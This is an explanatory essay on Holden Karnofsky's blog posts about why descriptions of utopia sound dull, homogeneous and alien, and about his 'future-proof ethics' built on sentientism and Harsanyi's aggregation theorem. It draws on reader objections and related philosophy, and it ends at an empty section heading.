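# Holden Karnofsky on why utopias repel readers and on future-proof ethics

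## Why descriptions of utopia put readers off

Holden Karnofsky is an American writer and former foundation executive. In late 2021 and 2022, he published two sets of blog posts, the first on why descriptions of utopia sound unattractive and the second on an approach to ethics whose decisions would still look good after much more moral progress.

Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). He now works at the AI company Anthropic, where he focuses on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* credits him with leading work on the February 2026 version.

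The posts appeared on Cold Takes, a blog that Karnofsky introduced in July 2021 in *New blog*. He meant it for people who were curious about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, but had no background in it. He called it Cold Takes because he wrote most posts at least a month before publishing them. The last of the three utopia posts, *Utopia links*, was out by 23 December 2021, and the ethics posts followed in 2022. *About (+highlights)* describes the blog as no longer a priority.

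Both sets touch on four ideas from moral philosophy. Utilitarianism is the view that the right choice is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. Hedonism is the view that a life goes well only to the extent that it contains more pleasure and less pain. According to informed-desire theory, what is good for someone is what they would want if they knew enough about the options. According to pluralism about well-being, several things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person in themselves.

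### The silence about utopia

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky uses "utopia" to mean a possible future much better than the present, helped by greater wealth, knowledge and technology. He excludes communes people could found today and reforms a government could pass today. He complains that hardly anyone discusses such futures seriously, while dystopias get plenty of attention.

Karnofsky thinks this aversion to utopias skews judgement. Anyone weighing how much humanity's survival matters needs some idea of how well things could go, as well as how badly. Someone who pictures only the bad outcomes will underrate what is at stake, and someone who finds picturing utopia absurd will be tempted to ignore the long-run future and think only about the next few years. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky makes the same point about catastrophes. He argues that the worst of them deserve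 far more weight than the harm to their direct victims would suggest, because they could also destroy a glorious future, but a person who cannot believe in that future will see no reason to give them the extra weight.

Karnofsky's evidence that scholars say little about utopia is partly anecdotal. He looked for social science on which arrangements might work in a much richer world and found only Utopian Studies, a field rooted in literary criticism. Its main anthology, Claeys and Sargent's *Utopia Reader*, is almost entirely fiction. When he attended the annual conference of the Society for Utopian Studies and asked people why they had come, a common answer was that it was close by. Much of the discussion was about dystopia, and participants often used "utopian" to mean naive. He points out that economists have written extensively about auctions, so it seems reasonable to expect a few dozen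 papers on where society should be heading.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Karnofsky cross-posted his longer pieces, thought he had missed some relevant work. One pointed to HISTOPIA, a project of about 30 researchers under the historian Juan Pro Ruiz, and another to the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's book *Envisioning Real Utopias*. Neither is quite what he was looking for, because HISTOPIA studies utopias that people have already imagined or tried, and Wright's examples are mostly institutions that could exist now, which is close to what Karnofsky ruled out.

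People may scorn utopias out of fear. The philosophers Karl Popper and Isaiah Berlin argued that utopian aims license violence, since a person who believes a perfect society is within reach can justify almost any means of reaching it. Karnofsky, who admits he does not know their arguments deeply, sets this worry aside because strong views about how people should live today carry the same danger, and nobody scorns those. Even communism, the usual cautionary example, gets a warmer reception in modern discussion than utopia does. He opposes "ends justify the means" reasoning in any context and treats it as a separate topic.

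That reply overlooks Popper and Berlin's main point, which is that the better and more lasting the promised world, the more sacrifice it seems to excuse. Karnofsky wants people to place enormous value on humanity's long-run future, so his own view is open to this objection. His better defence is the method he recommends. He expects improvement through small steps and a great many individual decisions, some of which people will later reverse, and he does not want anyone to design a utopia from first principles and then build it. Popper recommended much the same method and called it piecemeal social engineering.

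### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Karnofsky's own explanation for the contempt is that past descriptions of utopia sound unappealing because of what describing one involves. He finds three recurring faults in them.

Utopias sound dull because they lack conflict. Guides to fiction recommend giving characters conflict so that readers care about them. People get satisfaction from overcoming difficulties, or just from contending with them, and their relationships depend on difficulty too. Jokes are usually at someone's expense, and friends bond by getting through something hard together. So a reader who pictures a world without trouble may, without noticing, also picture shallower friendships.

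Utopias sound homogeneous because a specific description has to show a particular way of living, and any one way of living appeals to only a small fraction of people. Readers then imagine everyone living that way, and it starts to sound compulsory. Karnofsky's example is that many people now treat sex about as casually as the characters of *Brave New World* do, which would once have sounded appalling as a rule for everyone. But people who prefer monogamy mostly stay monogamous without much pressure to stop, and he judges the change more good than bad.

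Descriptions of utopia sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they cannot easily name, and no invented world is as detailed as the real one, so something always seems to be missing. Most people also prefer to change things one step at a time. Karnofsky suggests that an accurate description of the present could sound like a horrible dystopia to most people who lived 1,000 years ago, or even 50, although life today is probably much better on the whole.

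These mechanisms do not all support his conclusion equally well. Homogeneity is a product of description, because a few pages can portray only one or two of the billions of lives a world has room for. Alienness depends largely on how different the described world is from the reader's own, and could fade with familiarity. Dullness is a bigger problem for his argument. If conflict supplies much of the meaning in life, a world without conflict would be worse to live in, and readers who recoil from it have noticed a real flaw. Karnofsky therefore also has to argue that a far better world could keep enough challenge. He tries to do this by sketching a range of utopias from cautious to radical, some of which keep competition, jealousy and disappointment.

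Karnofsky's main example is *Walden Two*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a planned community. Working from Wikipedia's summary, he notes that members work about four hours a day, choose a new place to work whenever they like, and spend the rest of their time on music, chess or tennis. Each of these sounds like an improvement on most people's lives, but he pictures fake smiles, half-hearted tennis and a vague pressure not to complain. After further details, including that the community raises children communally, discourages personal thanks, and has counsellors who help members follow the "Walden Code", he finds it nearly indistinguishable from *Brave New World*.

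The tennis is good evidence for his view, because nothing in that part of the summary is objectionable and it still repels him. The counsellors and the Code are weaker evidence, because a reader who dislikes these rules is objecting to the community itself. Widmer recounts in *Utopia and Liberty* that M. L. Berneri made a similar objection in 1950, concluding that most of history's imagined utopias deserved not to exist because they were openly or covertly authoritarian. If Berneri was right, the bad reputation of literary utopias is partly deserved.

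In *Brave New World* (1932), Aldous Huxley deliberately uses the same three features. The state engineers and raises all children. A young man recalls with horror that he once had to wait nearly four weeks for a girl he wanted. The Savage, an outsider, claims the right to be unhappy, and accepts that this includes the risk of typhoid. Karnofsky thinks the turn from utopia to dystopia, for which readers often admire Huxley, almost "writes itself", since any detailed future already makes people worry about dullness, sameness and strangeness, and Huxley had only to exaggerate them. This explains well why the genre is easy to write, but it does less to defend the world Huxley described, where the state's control over people would be bad however anyone presented it.

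A writer can avoid all three faults by describing less. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick presents utopia as a framework within which people move freely between communities. The state protects rights and contracts, and anyone unhappy with their society can leave and start another. Readers can imagine whatever life they like, so nothing sounds compulsory. But Karnofsky sees a kind of paradox here. A utopia built on the abstract idea of choice is hard to picture and doesn't appeal to people, yet they are put off by one concrete enough to picture. The two modern visions he considers most successful, *Star Trek* and Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, avoid this problem by setting most of the action where an advanced civilisation meets hostile ones.

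### What several hundred people thought

Karnofsky based some of this on a survey he ran a few years before the posts. He collected utopias from existing writing, added some of his own, and had several hundred people rate the most appealing ones on a five-point scale. He recruited them through Positly, a service that finds participants for online studies. He had begun this work by January 2020, since Richard Ngo's *Characterising utopia* (2020) cites his finding that just describing a utopia makes it sound "top-down and centralized".

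No full description of a utopia averaged as high as 4, but single properties scored higher. Karnofsky reports averages of 4.5 or more for "no one goes hungry" and for the absence of violent conflict and of discrimination by race or gender.

The best-scoring full description resembled Nozick's framework. People in it may do anything that does not interfere with someone else's life, including buying or selling what they like and choosing their daily activities and their children's education. Technology and wealth let everyone afford whatever they want, and everyone feels happy and fulfilled and has strong friendships. Karnofsky had not expected it to score best, because his respondents overwhelmingly placed themselves on the political left. A description centred on government "performed horribly".

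It is hard to say how much of that success is due to freedom, because the winning text also promises riches, happiness and friends. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that freedom appeals to people only where scarcity has ended. The reader noted that a version without the lines about happiness, wealth and fulfilment still came third, which counts in favour of freedom. But the other leading descriptions all stressed abundance, and even the shorter text implied it, since people who can do whatever they want presumably have the means. A survey could test freedom and abundance separately by describing a free but poor world and a rich but tightly planned one. The same reader also thought that a utopia that depends on plenty for everyone may be harder to reach than it looks, because people disagree strongly about who should get what.

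The gap between people's reactions to individual properties and to whole worlds also needs careful interpretation. Suppose a description has ten features and each one puts off a different tenth of the respondents. Then 90 percent of respondents would accept any given feature, but every respondent would dislike one of the ten. This fits what Karnofsky says about homogeneity, but it also fits the less comfortable possibility that people want incompatible things and no single world would suit them all. He partly concedes this, observing that some people want to abolish economic inequality and others want to preserve it.

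Several hundred online participants also don't represent humanity. *Preferences for the long-term future*, a proposal for research of this kind, criticizes earlier studies for mostly using small samples, often very different from the general population. It recommends testing different framings to see how fragile people's preferences are. A commenter on *The long term future*, another survey run through Positly, considered such quick polls useful but would have wanted a nationally representative sample to learn what people currently think.

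The main difficulty is that respondents rated written descriptions of worlds rather than life in them, and a bigger sample would not fix this. They could give a 3 both to a world they would love once they lived in it and to one they would hate, so the scores show that the descriptions failed but not why.

### Orwell and the toothache

George Orwell took up the question decades earlier in an essay usually called "Can Socialists Be Happy?", which he published in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* in 1943 under the name John Freeman. (Karnofsky dates it to 1948.) Orwell begins with Dickens. The Cratchits, the poor family in *A Christmas Carol*, seem truly happy because for once they have enough to eat and because Christmas comes only once a year. The citizens of William Morris's and H. G. Wells's utopias have everything and seem lifeless. Swift could attack human society better than anyone, yet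 the noble horses he offered as an ideal are dreary. Christian writers describe Hell in detail but fall back on words like "bliss" for Heaven.

Orwell concludes that people cannot describe happiness, and perhaps cannot imagine it, except by contrast. This would explain why ideas of paradise change from age to age. Overworked and poor people, for example, pictured endless rest and streets of gold. He writes that most inventors of utopias resemble a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache.

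Karnofsky rightly regards Orwell's point as close to his own about dullness. But Orwell thinks the missing ingredient is relief from hunger, cold or pain, while Karnofsky thinks it is challenge, which people can have without anyone going hungry, as they do in sport. A world that abolished deprivation would permanently lose the contrast Orwell describes, but it could keep as much challenge as its people wanted. Karnofsky's version of the complaint therefore leaves more room for a utopia worth living in.

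Orwell's version fits the survey fairly well. The three high-scoring properties that Karnofsky lists are all absences of things people agreed were bad: hunger, violent conflict and discrimination. Orwell had seen the same split when reading Wells, since everyone wants to abolish the evils that Wells abolishes but hardly anyone wants to live in the world that results. He proposed that socialism aim for human brotherhood instead of happiness, and that it set a general direction without detailed prophecy.

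Karnofsky also gives up on describing utopia in detail, but he still believes it would be good. If even a true description of a wonderful world would sound bad, then the fact that existing descriptions sound bad is poor evidence that no such world is possible. This reasoning is sound, because evidence favours one hypothesis over another only when it is more likely under the first, and on his account people would dislike the descriptions whether or not such a world is possible. But it only removes an argument against utopia. For the positive case, Karnofsky relies on the record of gradual improvement so far and on a gut conviction that he calls "faith in the unseen".

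### Rival explanations and counterexamples

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the problem lies with the audience. In a passage Karnofsky quotes with interest in *Utopia links*, Hanson argues that people think about distant matters in a way that makes them look good to others, and about near ones in a way closer to what they really want. They praise peace and justice in the abstract but crave fights in which they might rise at someone else's expense, and a utopia offers few of those. This would also explain why fine-sounding properties were rated above descriptions of whole worlds in the survey. Hanson's account is less hopeful than Karnofsky's, because better writing would not solve the problem. Another reader suspected that people fear hope, citing friends who had spent years making peace with death and did not want to hear that they might live forever. A third blamed literature's need for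 tension and change. That may well hold for novels, but the survey's short descriptions had no plot and also fared badly.

Other readers suggested utopias they did like. Scott Alexander's Archipelago lets people found communities on any principles they choose, each on a new island, under a central government that does little except keep the peace. This is close to Nozick's framework with some concrete detail added, and about as hard to imagine living in. Ada Palmer's *Terra Ignota*, a four-novel series, has the diversity that most utopias lack, though the reader who recommended it called it a "not-quite-Utopia" and conceded that it feels alien. In Alicorn's story *Chaser 6*, the characters are digital people, minds like ours that run on computers, and they copy themselves and share the copies' memories. Karnofsky enjoyed it but expected some readers to find it dystopian.

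Kenny Easwaran, another reader, observed that the hero of the film *Her* suffers about as much as anyone in a romantic comedy, with a painful break-up and a confusing new relationship with his computer's operating system. He lives in a Los Angeles with clean air, affordable apartments and a subway to the beach. Karnofsky adds television programmes such as *The Great British Baking Show* and *Ted Lasso*, in which people compete and fall out over things that have little to do with violence or material need, though he admits that seeing these as utopias takes "mental gymnastics". They appeal partly because nobody presents them as utopias, and the viewer follows the characters while the pleasant world stays in the background.

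The most difficult counterexample for Karnofsky is the epilogue to *Worth the Candle*, a 254-chapter serial. Its characters choose which heaven to live in, everyone's physical needs are met, and everything depends on consent. One reader felt they would enjoy living there, which is the reaction Karnofsky says descriptions of utopia fail to produce. He had not read it, because of its length. But anyone who reaches the epilogue has already chosen to read some 250 chapters by the same author, while the people in his survey were given only a paragraph to read.

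## Future-proof ethics and the beings that count

If Karnofsky is right that people dislike good futures partly because those futures are strange, then strangeness is also a weak reason to reject a moral view. He began his second set of posts on 2 February 2022 with *Future-proof ethics*. In it, he looks for an ethics that would survive moral progress better than common sense, by which he means the intuitions about right and wrong that people absorb from their peers.

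Karnofsky uses "moral progress" to mean a person's own progress as well as society's. Some readers will want to avoid choices that later generations find abhorrent, and others will want to make choices they themselves would approve of after more thinking and learning. He also has a practical reason for caring, because he thinks some of the best opportunities to do good lie in problems that few people yet recognise as great moral issues.

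### The case against common sense

Karnofsky takes his historical evidence from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Almost everywhere, people once thought a father had a duty to beat his wife and children, and homosexuality was a hanging offence. Nations in the Americas condoned plantation slavery until the middle of the nineteenth century. Lynch mobs in the United States tortured and burned people at picnics well into the twentieth century. Appiah expects our descendants to find some of our own practices just as incomprehensible.

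Many of the people who did these things were following the norms around them. Karnofsky infers that anyone who relies on prevailing norms today runs the same risk, even though the norms have changed. He quotes an article on conservatism that defends this method. It argues that communities pass down wisdom as quick intuitions, like the one that leads British people to queue at a bus stop without thinking, and that people can trust their moral feelings once a community has cultivated them rightly. Karnofsky thinks most people approach ethics roughly this way, including many who would never call themselves conservative.

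Karnofsky's alternative is "systemization", which means choosing a few principles that one deeply believes and deriving everything else from them. He thinks intuitions are sometimes good and sometimes distorted, because people believe what suits them, such as that their own nation or sex is superior. They also follow fashion, mistake disgust at unfamiliar people for moral disapproval, and judge complicated matters badly, for instance by picturing one person whom an economic policy would help or hurt. Nobody can check thousands of intuitions for such faults, but a person can examine a few principles closely and keep those that seem least likely to be products of their time.

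He adds two analogies. People can guess quite well how a vase will fall off a desk, but they can predict far better with the law of gravitation, especially in unfamiliar situations. In legal systems, judges are supposed to apply written rules consistently instead of doing what feels right, which leaves less room for their moods and biases.

Neither analogy proves very much. Physicists can check the law of gravitation against falling objects, but a moral system can be checked only against other moral judgements, which are what Karnofsky wants it to correct. Rules can also be both consistent and unjust, as the laws that governed slavery were. One reader pointed out that Roman Catholic moral teaching is systematic too, and asks believers to follow its principles even where they conflict with modern intuition. Systemization therefore can't do much by itself, and the results depend mostly on which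 principles a person chooses.

Karnofsky chooses two principles: thin utilitarianism, which gives everyone's interests consistent weights and adds up benefits across individuals, and sentientism, which determines whose interests to include. He considered other well-known theories, including deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules. He thinks they have real merits but give little guidance on questions such as which of many worthy charities would do the most good with a donation. He says he does not "unreservedly endorse" the system he describes, and that in practice he compromises between it and common sense.

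### Who counts

Much of what people now regard as moral progress came from recognising interests that earlier generations ignored. Karnofsky quotes examples from *The Expanding Circle* by the philosopher Peter Singer. A Greek tombstone from the fifth century BC praises Pythion of Megara for killing seven men, and then for bringing sorrow to no one on earth. Plato proposed, as an improvement, that Greeks at war should stop enslaving other Greeks and enslave only foreigners. More recently, powerful people have dismissed the interests of other nations, other ethnic groups, women and children.

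Sentientism is the main principle Karnofsky knows of that might expand the moral circle as far as it should go. It counts any being that can feel pleasure or suffering as a "person" for ethical purposes. He takes this test from Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who thought the question was "Can they suffer?" rather than whether they can reason or talk. The principle includes all humans. It would also include farm animals, extraterrestrials, digital people and reinforcement learners (AI systems that learn by trial and error from rewards) if they can feel pleasure or suffering. The post does not argue that any existing AI system can do so.

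Factory farms treat billions of animals horribly, so if animals have a significant capacity for suffering, reducing that harm could matter more than many causes that feel more compelling. Karnofsky finds such conclusions uncomfortable, but he worries that much of his discomfort comes from not wanting to seem weird or from reluctance to care a great deal about creatures unlike himself, which are motives he is trying to get away from.

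In a footnote, Karnofsky separates the question of who counts from the question of what is good for them. A person might believe that only beings able to feel pleasure and suffering matter, and also that we should care about what those beings want, not just how they feel. Suppose a woman would rather learn that her husband is unfaithful than live happily deceived. Her interests count because she can feel, but it doesn't follow that the happy deception is good for her. Sentientism is therefore compatible with informed-desire theory and pluralism about well-being, as well as with hedonism, which Karnofsky leaves out of his system.

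The separation is less clear when Karnofsky discusses how much each being counts. He writes that the key question in weighing someone's interests is how sentient they are. By that measure, a being with faint feelings and elaborate plans would get little weight, even if it cared mostly about its plans.

One reader suggested amending the definition of "sentient" to mean able to prefer some states to others. Pleasure and pain would then be two preference-like states among several, and the definition would avoid some of the deeper puzzles about consciousness. Karnofsky called this reasonable. But a chess program also ranks states when it weighs the loss of a bishop against a stronger position, and hardly anyone thinks it has interests. Unless preferences must involve feeling, the moral circle may have to include chess programs, but that requirement would bring back the puzzles about consciousness.

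Another reader doubted that history shows a steadily widening circle, because people have also stopped giving moral weight to ghosts and dead ancestors. A third replied that people stopped after learning that these beings have no consciousness. That reply fits sentientism, since the principle stays the same while beliefs about what can feel improve. But a historical trend alone can't justify the principle, because the circle has shrunk in some ways as well as grown.

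### Progress or mere change

A common objection to the post was that future people's opinions are no reason to change ours. They will judge us harshly, as we judge the past, but that may show only that their views differ from ours. A visitor from 1400 might see moral collapse in the present. One reader asked what we should do if we knew an immortal totalitarian regime was about to take over the world, since the surest way to future-proof our ethics would be to adopt its beliefs now.

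Karnofsky replied in a follow-up post, *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*. By moral progress he means changes that the reader considers improvements, whether because they come closer to an objective truth or because they result from better knowledge and reasoning, and not just any change that happens to occur. The regime's doctrines would not qualify, however long they lasted.

Karnofsky thinks the objection came from two opposite camps. Moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, care about what is right and not about what anyone will think of it. They can accept his framework by reading "progress" as movement towards the truth. The people he calls "super-anti-realists" think morality is purely subjective and that there is nothing interesting to say about improving it. He calls this view silly. He expects most people who profess it to waver when they consider a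 case such as the growing acceptance of homosexuality, and he concedes that he has nothing to offer those who don't. One reader who accepted the label complained that Karnofsky had wrongly described such people as following the standards of their time. This reader followed the standards of their own brain, and jaywalked without guilt even if the neighbours disapproved.

Karnofsky places himself between the camps. He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares greatly about what a version of himself who had learned and reflected more would think of his choices. He compares this to his view of art. He considers taste in art subjective, but he still thinks it makes sense to talk about great art and would mildly like to improve his own taste.

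He called this position "moral quasi-realism". In the comments on LessWrong, a forum where he also published the follow-up, a reader pointed out that philosophers already use "quasi-realism" for the view that nothing is objectively right or wrong and that moral judgements do not express beliefs, but that people may still legitimately call some of them true. Karnofsky also denies objective morality, but he aims to live by the principles we would embrace if we were more thoughtful and better informed. The commenter explained that he holds an ideal observer theory if those principles deserve to be called true, and is otherwise an anti-realist who happens to have that aim. Karnofsky replied that he hadn't known of the established usage and that he finds it unimportant whether principles can be "true".

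Another complaint was that the approach is circular, because Karnofsky uses moral progress to choose an ethical system but needs some ethical standard to recognise progress. The critic compared this to trusting a roommate to check your mathematics because you once checked his and found it correct. Karnofsky answered that not every claim can rest on a foundation, and that at some point people can only say how things seem to them and see whether others agree.

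This is a fair answer, since most ethical theories would fail if they had to justify their own starting points. But it weakens the claim implied by "future-proof" and "ahead of the curve", which suggest an outside test, like later events confirming or refuting a forecast. Karnofsky's definition provides no such test. If people in 2200 reject sentientism, he can say they have not made progress, and they can say the same about him.

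### Drifting towards what feels good

The most developed criticism on LessWrong concerned the causes of moral change. The commenter thought it reasonable for a person to defer to their later self, who will probably have thought more, but not for a society to defer to its descendants. To show why apparent moral progress proves little, the commenter posted a graph of random walks, paths in which every step goes in a random direction. The graph showed each path's distance from its endpoint over time. That distance must fall to zero, so even a random path seems to approach a goal when viewed from its endpoint, which is how people view history when they judge it by present values.

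The commenter did not think morality changes at random. In the commenter's rough model, moral ideas spread because they sound good and feel good to believe, help people solve practical problems such as growing crops, make people happier, or lead people to have more children. The practical pressures were strong in poor farming villages but weaken in rich societies, where ideas that sound good have more influence. That could explain the acceptance of homosexuality, which the commenter welcomed, but the same process could later favour ideas that sound wonderful but do harm. The worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure of something valuable tends to stop tracking it once people push hard on the measure.

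Karnofsky replied that he had never claimed today's society is morally better overall, and had no plan to defer to whatever his future self or future society thinks. He asks what he would think after doing the kinds of things he expects to lead to progress. He calls the change in attitudes to homosexuality progress because he endorses it, and he wants to get ahead of more changes like it. The commenter apologised for probably misreading him and agreed that some processes of reflection deserve trust, but still thought it an open question whether ordinary cultural change is one of them.

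Karnofsky's reply successfully defends his definition of progress, but the criticism still weakens his use of history. He uses past reforms to suggest that careful reasoning can anticipate future ones. If reforms came mostly from wealth or changing circumstances, we can learn little from them about where careful reasoning will lead. Another commenter thought most did, and gave the example of cousin marriage. Americans have grown less tolerant of it, apparently because of beliefs about genetic risk, while many Muslim societies still accept it, perhaps because strong family bonds are valuable where people find it hard to trust strangers.

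### Bentham's record

Bentham (1747–1832) is Karnofsky's best historical example of someone who reasoned his way ahead of his time. He called for the abolition of slavery and the death penalty, equal rights for women, a right to divorce, an end to physical punishment of children, and decriminalisation of homosexual acts. He was also an early advocate of animal rights.

Critics reply that this record may be due to the kind of people who became utilitarians rather than to utilitarianism. People who took up a radical new philosophy around 1800 may have been unusually willing to question convention, and might have reached the same conclusions without utilitarianism. Karnofsky partly agrees, calling the record "far from a slam dunk" but interesting and suggestive. He thinks that even if the early utilitarians themselves deserve the credit, their success is a reason to take seriously the moral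 judgements of people drawn to utilitarianism and sentientism today.

One reader's counterexample was the judge James Fitzjames Stephen, a utilitarian who attacked John Stuart Mill's defence of women's rights. The same reader wondered whether the best-known utilitarians are famous partly because their causes won. If so, a list of famous names would overstate how often utilitarians were right. Karnofsky's fallback position also has a weakness. Bentham held his views against nearly everyone around him, but a person can now pick up utilitarianism and sentientism from friends in the effective altruism movement, and so hold them as intuitions learned from peers.

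### When the circle includes insects

Sentientism becomes more demanding as the number of beings that might feel grows. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argue that principles of this kind could lead people to give human interests far less weight. The paper circulated as a draft in 2025 and was published in *Ethics* in April 2026. It criticizes recent books by Jonathan Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane, but does not discuss Karnofsky.

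Their argument about insects starts from the moral premise that we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for experiences such as pain and pleasure. It adds the scientific premise that many insects have at least a millionth of the average human's capacity. Earth has about 10<sup>19</sup> insects, so at a millionth each they would matter as much as ten trillion people, more than a thousand times the human population. Even at a billionth each, they would slightly outweigh humanity.

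Many philosophers who are not utilitarians hold that any being able to deliberate consciously as well as a human deserves at least equal rights, and AI systems may soon be able to do so. That possibility also complicates the most natural reply about insects, that richer minds deserve more concern. If that principle puts humans above ants, it would also put a sufficiently sophisticated AI system above humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously self-serving to suppose that humans stand just above the one threshold that matters.

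The two philosophers complain that the books approach such conclusions and then retreat. Birch, for example, leaves it to panels of citizens to decide which precautions are proportionate, and human panels will surely favour humans. If species got seats according to their numbers and probable sentience, insects could have about a hundred representatives for every human one, even assuming only a 10 percent chance that they have a millionth of human sentience. The philosophers claim only that humanity loses its priority if certain common principles are right. One is tempted to accept that loss of priority, while the other would rather revise the principles.

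Karnofsky's rule for weighing interests is very close to their moral premise, so the argument about insects applies to him too. He is less open to the charge of retreating, because he presents his moderation as a compromise with common sense, not as a consequence of his principles. He also applies utilitarian reasoning only in limited areas, such as where to donate, but this leaves him without an answer to how much insects should count when a donor has to choose between them and people. Given his method, he can't easily dismiss the conclusion as absurd, since intuitions that favour one's own kind are the first he tells readers to distrust. Yet that distrust would count against every objection to widening the moral circle, including the sound ones, so it can't show where the circle should stop.

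His distinction between who counts and what is good for them does help with one version of the problem. In a July 2025 blog post, *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, Schwitzgebel borrows an invention from Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*, a fly engineered to spend its few hours of adult life in bliss. Suppose there is only a 0.1 percent chance that yayflies feel anything, and that if they do, each gets a millionth of the pleasure in a human lifetime. Suppose also that keeping one person alive for a day costs as much as producing 100 million flies, and that a human life lasts 100,000 days, a deliberately generous round number. The expected pleasure from spending the money on flies, measured in human lifetimes, is then

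0.001 × 100,000,000 × 100,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000.

Schwitzgebel mistakenly gives the answer as a thousand, but his point holds with either figure. He offers the result as a reason to doubt classical utilitarianism, which counts pleasure as the only good. Karnofsky can accept that yayflies would matter and still deny that breeding them is better than supporting human lives, because a yayfly has only pleasure. The same reply would not apply to digital people, who would have plans and friendships.

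## Adding up benefits across many people

The yayfly sum multiplies a tiny benefit by a huge number of beings. Karnofsky justifies this with a result from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in a 1955 paper that anyone who accepts a few assumptions about ethics and risk must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of each individual's well-being. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains that Harsanyi gave three arguments for summing in the same paper. Karnofsky relies mainly on the one called the aggregation theorem.

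### Four assumptions and a sum

In *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, a companion to *Future-proof ethics*, Karnofsky looks for an ethics based on what other people need and want, as opposed to the giver's own preferences, self-image or sense of debt. He thinks anyone with that aim will find four assumptions attractive:

- A particular set of persons matters ethically, such as all humans or all beings that can feel.
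- For each of these persons, some states of the world are better than others.
- Expected utility theory describes both what is good for a person and what is good overall. Each outcome has a number, its utility, and the value of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- If one state of the world is better than another for at least one person and worse for nobody, it is ethically better. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

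Harsanyi proved that anyone who accepts all four should maximise the expected value of

W<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub> + W<sub>2</sub>U<sub>2</sub> + ... + W<sub>N</sub>U<sub>N</sub>,

where U<sub>1</sub> is how good the outcome is for person 1, W<sub>1</sub> is the weight that person gets, and so on for all N people. Utility can stand for pleasure, satisfied desires or anything else that makes a life go well.

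The expected-utility assumption is the hardest to grasp. It implies that a nice meal is exactly as good as some small chance, perhaps 1 in 10,000, of finding a long-lost relative. Its defenders argue that anyone who violates it can be led into a series of bets that is certain to leave them worse off. Karnofsky is more inclined to keep this assumption than the seemingly harmless ones about who matters and the Pareto principle.

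He illustrates the theorem with four people, A, B, C and D, who care only about their own money and value every dollar equally. One action leaves each of them with $2,000. Another leaves D with $6,000 and the rest with $1,000 each. The equal split looks better, but consider a lottery that picks one of the four at random to have the $6,000. Each person can then expect

0.25 × $6,000 + 0.75 × $1,000 = $2,250,

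so all four prefer the lottery to a certain $2,000, and by the Pareto principle it is ethically better. The lottery has four possible results, one for each winner, and the best of them must be at least as good as a random draw among them. If the person choosing favours nobody, the four results are equally good, so simply giving D the $6,000 also beats the equal split.

Real people value an extra dollar less as they get richer. If every doubling of their money were worth the same to them, all four would take the certain $2,000, and would give it up only for a chance at a prize above $16,000. The theorem still holds, because it adds up utility rather than money. Karnofsky favours redistribution from rich to poor because an extra dollar is worth more to the poor.

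The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and expected utility theory supplies no common unit for comparing people. Suppose A and B have utilities of 10 and 20 in one situation, and 25 and 10 in another. The second has the higher total, 35 against 30. But multiplying all of B's utilities by ten doesn't change which gambles are better for B, and it gives the first situation the higher total, 210 against 125. Karnofsky doubts that anyone has a satisfactory unit and settles for weights that seem fair. He thinks the choice of weights matters little in practice, since almost any sensible ones lead to the same controversial conclusions.

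The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's utilities only represent a ranking of gambles, and that nothing in the theorem connects them with well-being. If they were the square roots of well-being, adding them up would favour the worse off, which utilitarians do not intend. Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi against this objection in *Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*. Karnofsky does not have to settle this dispute, because his conclusions about large numbers depend only on adding up the utilities.

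### Utility legions

Karnofsky thinks most current controversy about utilitarianism comes from what he calls "utility legions", groups so large and so easily benefited that their interests outweigh every other moral consideration. He modelled the term on Nozick's "utility monster", a single being who gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to it.

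His derivation starts with two individuals. Let A be a member of a large group, such as a hen in a battery cage, and let B be a person outside it. If A matters at all, then a small benefit to A outweighs some even smaller harm to B. Sparing the hen its cage might be worth three cents of B's money. Now take a very large harm to B. Expected utility theory implies that, for some number K, a 1/K chance of the large harm is better for B than the certain small harm. Since swapping the small harm for that chance makes no difference to A, the swap is an improvement overall by the Pareto principle. The benefit to A therefore also outweighs a 1/K chance of the large harm to B.

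The next step involves K hens just like A. Sparing one of them the cage, chosen at random, gives each hen a 1/K chance of the benefit. A gamble with a 1/K chance of sparing all K hens gives each hen the same chance, so the two options are equally good. A 1/K chance of benefiting all K hens therefore outweighs a 1/K chance of the large harm to B. Because the probabilities are equal, benefiting all K hens outweighs the large harm itself.

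Most people agree that preventing a case of malaria is worth $5, but not that preventing a million cases is worth a million times as much. Karnofsky replies that the millionth patient benefits as much as the first, so valuing that case less reflects the giver's feelings rather than the patients' interests.

Karnofsky applies the argument to three groups. The first is the hundreds of millions of people who live in extreme poverty. Anyone who would spend thousands of dollars to save one child drowning in a pond seems committed to doing the same for each distant child. The second group, farmed animals, is far more numerous. Even someone who values a chicken at 1 percent of a human may do more good by donating to help chickens, if the donation can help over a hundred times as many chickens as people. Future people could be the largest group. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that there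 could be more than 10<sup>38</sup> of them.

Karnofsky admits that a morality centred on such groups would feel alien. People usually help each other within a society and can see how those they help respond, but a legion mostly gives nothing back, so ethics starts to resemble keeping score.

### Beach days and bednets

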